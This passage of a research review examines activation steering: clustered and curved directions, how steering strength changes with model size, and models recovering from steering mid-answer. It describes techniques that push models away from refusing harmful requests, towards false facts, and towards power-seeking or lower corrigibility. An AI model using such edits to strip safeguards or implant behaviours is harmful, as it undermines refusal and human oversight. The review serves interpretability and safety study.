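In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used clustering to show that steering directions differ, but not to steer the model. They clustered the negative activations for corrigibility in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and computed a direction from each cluster to its paired positive activations. These directions differed substantially from the overall mean difference and formed separate groups.

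This is the most direct evidence that one direction can be a poor summary, but sorting prompts by their negative activations can itself make the directions diverge. Suppose half the negative activations are at (0, −3), half are at (0, 3), and every positive one is at (1, 0). The differences are again (1, 3) and (1, −3), but only because the negative activations differ, not because the model has two ways of representing corrigibility. Steering each group separately would still bring the activations closer to the target than using a single direction.

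Raval and colleagues' steering method uses a curved path instead of clusters. It applies polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which describes an activation by its coordinates and their products, and keeps the few combinations that vary most. The method takes a fixed step in this new space, estimates which activation corresponds to the result, and adds back unchanged the part of the original activation that the new space could not describe. A straight step in the new space is a curve in the original one, so the size and direction of the edit depend on the starting activation.

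The table compares Curveball steering with a mean-difference direction in the Llama model and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a trait score out of 100 for written answers.

| Behaviour | Llama, Curveball | Llama, mean difference | Phi, Curveball | Phi, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
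| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering beat linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight on written answers, with one tie. It was far worse on humour and rudeness in Llama, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms linear steering is too strong.

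Raval and colleagues found the divergent cluster directions for corrigibility in Llama, but the single direction did slightly better in that case. Divergent directions were therefore not enough to predict that a more flexible edit would work better.

### What clustering repairs

The better explanation for most of these gains is that the edit adapts to the starting activation. IDEEA's comparison with single-direction head steering is good evidence that this helps with truthfulness, because both methods use the same kind of heads and the same formula. SEA and Curveball steering don't choose between clusters, but they do adapt to the starting activation and can also outperform a fixed vector.

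There is much less evidence that clustering helps with behaviours whose directions cancel when averaged, and sometimes they should cancel. Suppose the first coordinate in the original example represents the behaviour and the second represents the answer letter, with A correct in half of the pairs and B in the other half. The mean, (1, 0), is then the direction we want. Clustering would recover (1, 3) and (1, −3), each of which mostly pushes the model towards one letter. Gao and colleagues averaged directions over different letterings to remove this effect, and clustering could reintroduce it. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the prompts in a cluster share an answer letter or a template.

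A change in prompt style could also send prompts to the wrong cluster. In the cooking and law example, a new template that shifts every activation by (15, 0) would move the cooking questions to (15, 0), closer to the law centre than to their own. If the two groups needed different directions, the method would use the wrong one for the cooking questions, although neither the questions nor the behaviour had changed. Blending would not prevent this, because its weights depend on the same distances.

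IDEEA's tests don't measure this risk. The dictator game and the toxicity test changed the topic along with the wording, and neither had a matching test in the original style. The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, so the results provide no evidence about much larger ones. IDEEA also still uses the probe to choose heads, and choosing among several directions for a head will not help much if that head barely affects later layers.

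## Steering in small and very large models

Most experiments so far have used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the largest open models are more than ten times that size. A list of heads found in a small model can't be applied to a large one, so comparisons across sizes test the method instead. The few researchers who have made such comparisons disagree about whether the same method still has a useful effect in larger models.

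### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that steering weakened as model size increased. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question asks for help with something harmful, such as stealing money, and offers a refusing answer and a complying one, labelled A and B. Ali and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction for refusal at every layer, added or subtracted it at one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the refusing answer changed.

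The largest effect at any layer was smaller in the larger models. They fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where y is the largest change in the probability of the refusing answer and x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. More than 90% of the fall therefore lies between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and making the model five times larger after that changes almost nothing. The curve also has three constants fitted to three models, so there is no data left over to test its shape. At 1 billion parameters it gives a change of 1.66, which is impossible for a probability. Even at face value, it levels off at 0.08 and does not predict that steering will stop working.

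Steering strength may explain some of the fall. Ali and colleagues scaled the vector to the typical length of the activation differences, and they list scaling it up in larger models as future work. But the same vector has less effect when the residual-stream vector is longer, so Liu measured the strength of single-neuron edits relative to that length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) does the same for whole-layer steering, but its four models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show the effect of size.

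The chat models' training also limits how far steering can move them. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes, and Ali and colleagues suggest that training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. If the three models started at different distances from that maximum, their gains from steering would differ even if they were equally steerable.

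### False answers in Gemma 3

A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, compares steering windows in Gemma 3 models of several sizes. Its author had Anthropic's model Claude run the experiment, which tries to make each model answer a factual question incorrectly. The first question was what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering direction was the activation on "owl" in a sentence calling the caracara an owl, minus the activation on "hawk" in the same sentence calling it a hawk. The author plotted how often the answers contained "owl" at each steering strength, and what share of five simple Python problems the model got wrong. The steering window is the range of strengths at which the model answers "owl" but can still write code.

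This window was narrower in larger models, and the largest had none because their text became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author then tried two more questions on the three smallest models, steering from Canberra to Sydney and from Mercury to Venus, and the window again narrowed with size.

The test is too small to establish a trend. The larger models were tested on only one question, each coding problem was worth 20 points, and a search for "owl" would also count "it is not an owl". Each direction came from a single contrast pair. In the caracara test, both words in that pair were wrong, so there was no particular reason to expect the direction to weaken "falcon". Larger models are also more likely to strongly favour the right answer, in which case a false answer would take more steering to produce. This would hinder attempts to implant false beliefs, but not necessarily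 attempts to change tone or refusal.

The author accepts much of this. They think specific false facts are probably unusually hard to steer towards, and that their inexperience may have made the results worse. But the difference between model sizes worries them. They guess that larger models recall facts through circuits that cover more layers and tolerate more noise.

Two commenters thought the method might be the problem. One suggested that larger models represent concepts in more complicated shapes, so a straight shift produces activations the model would never normally have. The other recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. This commenter had also developed a method that uses directions in the model's weights, and reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Although the commenter was reporting on their own method,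 the result suggests that the narrowing window may be a problem with simple vectors more than with large models.

### Recovery during an answer

A steered model can also go off topic and then return to the question while the edit is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while amplifying an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every generated token. In one case, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions and asked it how to calculate probabilities. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

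An AI judge split each response into attempts wherever the model openly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. A response counted as a recovery only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. Recoveries made up 3.8% of responses from Llama-3.3-70B and fewer than 1% from Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models.

The difference in strength between models can't easily explain this, because the researchers tuned the strength for each feature until first attempts averaged 30 points. They also ran several controls:

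- Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.
- Directions computed from Wikipedia text instead of autoencoder features gave a recovery rate of 3.6% in the 70-billion-parameter model.
- Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to similar random features left it at 4.2%, within the margin of error.

Another control tested whether the model restarts because it detects the edit. McKenzie and colleagues took the opening of a steered response and let the unsteered model continue it. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model start again, and steering makes recovery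 harder.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. The openings were matched in length, so on-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

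The 3.8% figure does not measure how much steering a large model cancels. More than 96% of the responses contained no successful restart, and the judge could not count responses that returned to the topic without openly restarting. Open recovery also can't explain the Llama 2 result, because Ali and colleagues scored a choice between two answers, so the model had no chance to go wrong and then restart.

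The study also does not isolate the effect of model size. The 70-billion-parameter model is a later Llama release than the 8-billion-parameter one, and the other three models come from another family. McKenzie and colleagues also applied steering at different relative depths, 41% of the way through the layers in the largest model and between 48% and 62% in the others.

### One direction from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

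In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) transferred a steering direction from a small Qwen3 model to much larger ones. The direction shortens step-by-step reasoning by making the model check its work less often.

To build it, Vitenko trained two networks on Qwen3-1.7B, one to describe an activation in words and one to rebuild an activation from a description. Vitenko then found 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to doubt itself, usually with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each point, Vitenko replaced the description's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue, rebuilt both versions, and subtracted one from the other. Averaging the differences gives a direction N of length 1. The edit is

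h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · N

where h is the residual stream at one layer. It applies at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, after the first 256 tokens. Because α is a multiple of the stream's own length, it is much easier to compare across models than a raw multiplier.

The streams of two models have different dimensions, so N can't be copied directly. Vitenko ran the same text through the small model and each larger one, and fitted a linear map between their activations. The table shows results on 400 mathematics questions.

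| Model | Layer edited | α | Accuracy, unsteered | Change in accuracy, points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 90.2% | −2.1 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 97.8% | −0.1 | 31.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 99.0% | −0.6 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 99.2% | −0.8 | 35.1% |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the map or the size of the disturbance can't explain the shorter answers. In the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, the mapped direction shortened answers more than a mean difference computed from the larger model itself.

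The savings are similar partly because of the tuning. On separate questions, Vitenko chose the α that brought each larger model's saving closest to the small model's, provided that accuracy fell by no more than one point and the number of runs reaching the length limit no more than doubled. The table therefore shows that each model had a usable steering strength, not that all the models are equally steerable. This is enough to rule out the claim that simple directions stop working somewhere below 235 billion parameters.

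The required strength was highest in the largest model, where the added vector was one and a half times as long as the stream. At an α of 2, 39% of that model's runs reached the length limit, often because of loops, so the upper end of its window is close. But the two middle models needed less strength than the smallest, so the requirement didn't rise steadily with size.

On 128 competition problems, the edit lowered accuracy by 7.0, 3.2, 5.4 and 5.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Harder problems may need more of the checks that the edit removes. The two largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters per token, so the range of sizes is narrower when measured by parameters in use.

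### Other comparisons within a family

Comparisons within one model family avoid some of these problems, but they also favour the smaller model in some cases and the larger in others. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 16 combinations of dataset and steering method, using a score that combines success, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in eight combinations and the larger in two, while the other six were inconclusive.

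In Pythia models, by contrast, steering became more effective with size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that its average effect grew about 3.4 times between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, levelling off from 2.8 billion. The number of concepts classed as steerable rose from five to nine out of 23, though the study assigns that label by how well a layer aligns with the output matrix, not by the result of steering. The smallest models may have represented some of the concepts poorly. Steering could therefore improve with size while a model is still learning a concept, then become harder for other reasons.

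Small edits can still help in large models. Feng and colleagues edited individual dimensions in a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B, which raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.7% on BoolQ's yes/no questions and from 98.6% to 99.2% on a test of everyday cause and effect. The second score could rise by at most 1.4 points, so its small gain doesn't show that the edit works poorly on this model.

### What "diffuse" could mean

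One explanation for weaker steering is that larger models carry their signals more diffusely. "Diffusely" can mean several things, and these predict different effects for one-head and whole-layer edits.

| Meaning of "diffuse" | One-head edit | Whole-layer edit | Evidence across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has more heads | Weaker, if each head contributes a smaller share | No change | Removal of one head in two OLMo models |
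| A behaviour depends on more heads | Weaker | Weaker only if those heads lie in many layers | Several ablation studies, with conflicting results |
| Each head spreads its attention over more tokens | No direct change at the edited head | Weaker only if the edit covers few token positions | Attention patterns, but no steering tests |
| Other components compensate | Weaker | Weaker, if later layers respond | Present at several sizes, with no reported trend |
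| More layers follow the edit | Weaker, if later layers dilute or oppose it | The same | No separate test |

Llama 2 has 1,024 attention heads at 7 billion parameters and 5,120 at 70 billion, but these counts alone don't show how a behaviour depends on the heads. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that removing one head from the first layer changed about 15% of output tokens in OLMo 1B and about 5% in OLMo 7B. This fits the prediction that removing a single head has less effect in a larger model. However, a steering edit can be made stronger, so a head whose removal matters less may still be usable for steering.

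*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved 80% of a model's performance on four simple tasks. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, larger models generally needed more components, although the types of component and the overall method stayed similar. But *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds only 3 to 11 heads behind induction, the copying of a pattern from earlier in the text, in models from 124 million to about 1 billion parameters. Pythia 410M used 11 of its 384 heads, while the larger Pythia 1B, which has only 128 heads, used three.

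Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many heads this took.

| Model | Which person received an object | Repeating a random sequence | Facts that every size knew | Facts that this model knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
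| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Model size is a poor predictor of how many heads can be removed before recall fails. In Pythia 6.9B, the number was 93 for the shared facts and 4 for a different set. Recall of the shared facts was more concentrated in the larger model, failing after the removal of 93 of 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B, compared with 135 of 144 in Pythia 160M. The paper also gives two figures for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one removal in its table and eight in its text.

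Venkatesh attributes the contrast between the families to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, disabling one shared set of keys and values can affect six heads at once. Some of the apparent concentration in Qwen may therefore arise because one removal can affect several heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical component for facts was in the first layer, where damage may disrupt the processing of any text. Venkatesh's controls don't test this possibility because they removed heads from other layers. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data.

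Other results show that an effect can be concentrated in a few components even in a fairly large model. Campbell and colleagues made Llama 2 70B honest by copying activations at 46 heads, fewer than 1% of the total. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer on true-or-false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

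**Flatter attention.** A head's attention weights w sum to 1. If the edit adds v at every position, the head's weighted average therefore shifts by

Σ wᵢ · v = v

however flat the weights are. If the edit adds v at only one position, a later head that gives this position a weight of 0.5 picks up half of v, and one that gives it 0.05 picks up a twentieth. This leaves out the edit's effect on the weights themselves, but it shows that flat attention should do little to weaken an edit applied at every token.

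Attention may not get flatter as models grow. *Enhancing elusive clues in knowledge learning by contrasting attention of language models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B attends more to the correct clue in a text than the 8-billion-parameter version does, though the weight on the clue is still small. In *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026), two Qwen3 models that differ in size but have the same numbers of layers and heads spread their attention in very similar patterns. The arrangement of heads may affect this spread more than the number of parameters does.

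**Backup by other components.** *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the fall in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up 0.3. The study finds self-repair in several model families and sizes, but the amount varies greatly between tokens, and it reports no trend with size.

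Some of the repair that follows ablating a head is a side effect of normalisation. Ablation usually shortens the residual stream, so the final layer divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. This accounts for up to about 30% of the repair. Adding a steering vector usually lengthens the stream, so normalisation would shrink both the vector and the rest of the stream. Repair also comes from later neurons that normally subtract part of the head's contribution and subtract less once the head is gone.

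Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent backup works in this second way. They changed the signal in the important neurons in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer:

E = own + γ · λ

The first term is what the unit contributes regardless of the signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. It opposes the signal even in the unedited model, and opposes it less as the signal fades. Of 81 later units, 68 followed the line, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers chose units connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights among other units could be very different.

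If the same rule holds when the signal gets stronger, counterweights would reduce steering by a constant fraction. A model that cancels 30% of the signal could still be steered with about 1.4 times the strength. But Ahmad and colleagues confirmed the rule only within the signal's normal range, and the response flattened beyond it. They also didn't compare model sizes.

One commenter on the Gemma 3 post suggested that self-repair causes resistance to steering, and that dropout, the practice of switching off random units during training, causes self-repair. Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, because *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The link between self-repair and steering resistance is still untested, and a later component that replaces a missing signal might not cancel an added one.

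**More layers after the edit.** Ali and colleagues guess that larger models "drown out" the steering vector with more computation after it, but their own results don't fit this well. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, which leaves roughly 19 layers after the edit in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. Most of the drop in steering's effect came between the 7B and 13B models, with only five extra layers, and almost none came with the next 24. In Vitenko's experiment, the direction still worked as the number of layers after the edit rose from 8 to 27, although the model with 27 needed the greatest steering strength.

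Later layers could still weaken an edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a function vector at one layer and subtracting it at progressively later ones, in two models and on four word tasks. The study finds no evidence that the model quickly turns the vector into a lasting representation of the task that remains after the vector is removed. If the vector has to stay in the residual stream to work, anything later layers add could reduce its share of the stream. Researchers could test the effect of depth by changing only the layer they edit, keeping the model and the relative strength fixed, but they would also have to account for the different kinds of information in different layers.

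### Separating size from everything else

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Even within the Llama 2 family, the 70-billion-parameter model uses grouped-query attention and the two smaller ones do not. Training also matters, since behaviour changed only in the instruction-tuned versions when Herring and colleagues edited neurons in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in size or architecture that explained which of their 36 models were hard to steer.

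Differences in the target behaviour may explain much of the disagreement between the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 results. Vitenko made the models do less of something they often do, while the Gemma 3 post describes an attempt to make models contradict a fact they may have known well. Running each task on the other model family would show whether the family or the task matters more.

A fair comparison also needs the same limit on side effects at every model size. Raj chose the strongest useful edits that kept accuracy losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit, then checked them on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the edits still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. If researchers allow one model a larger accuracy loss than another, they can make it look more steerable even when both models respond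 to edits in the same way.

One could test the claim about diffuse signals by applying one-head and whole-layer edits to several sizes of model from one family, tuning the strength of each edit. If larger models spread a behaviour over more heads, the one-head edit should weaken faster than the whole-layer edit as models grow. If later layers counteract steering in general, both edits should weaken. None of these studies makes that comparison. The evidence on single heads comes mostly from removing them, and the evidence on steering at different sizes mostly from editing whole layers.
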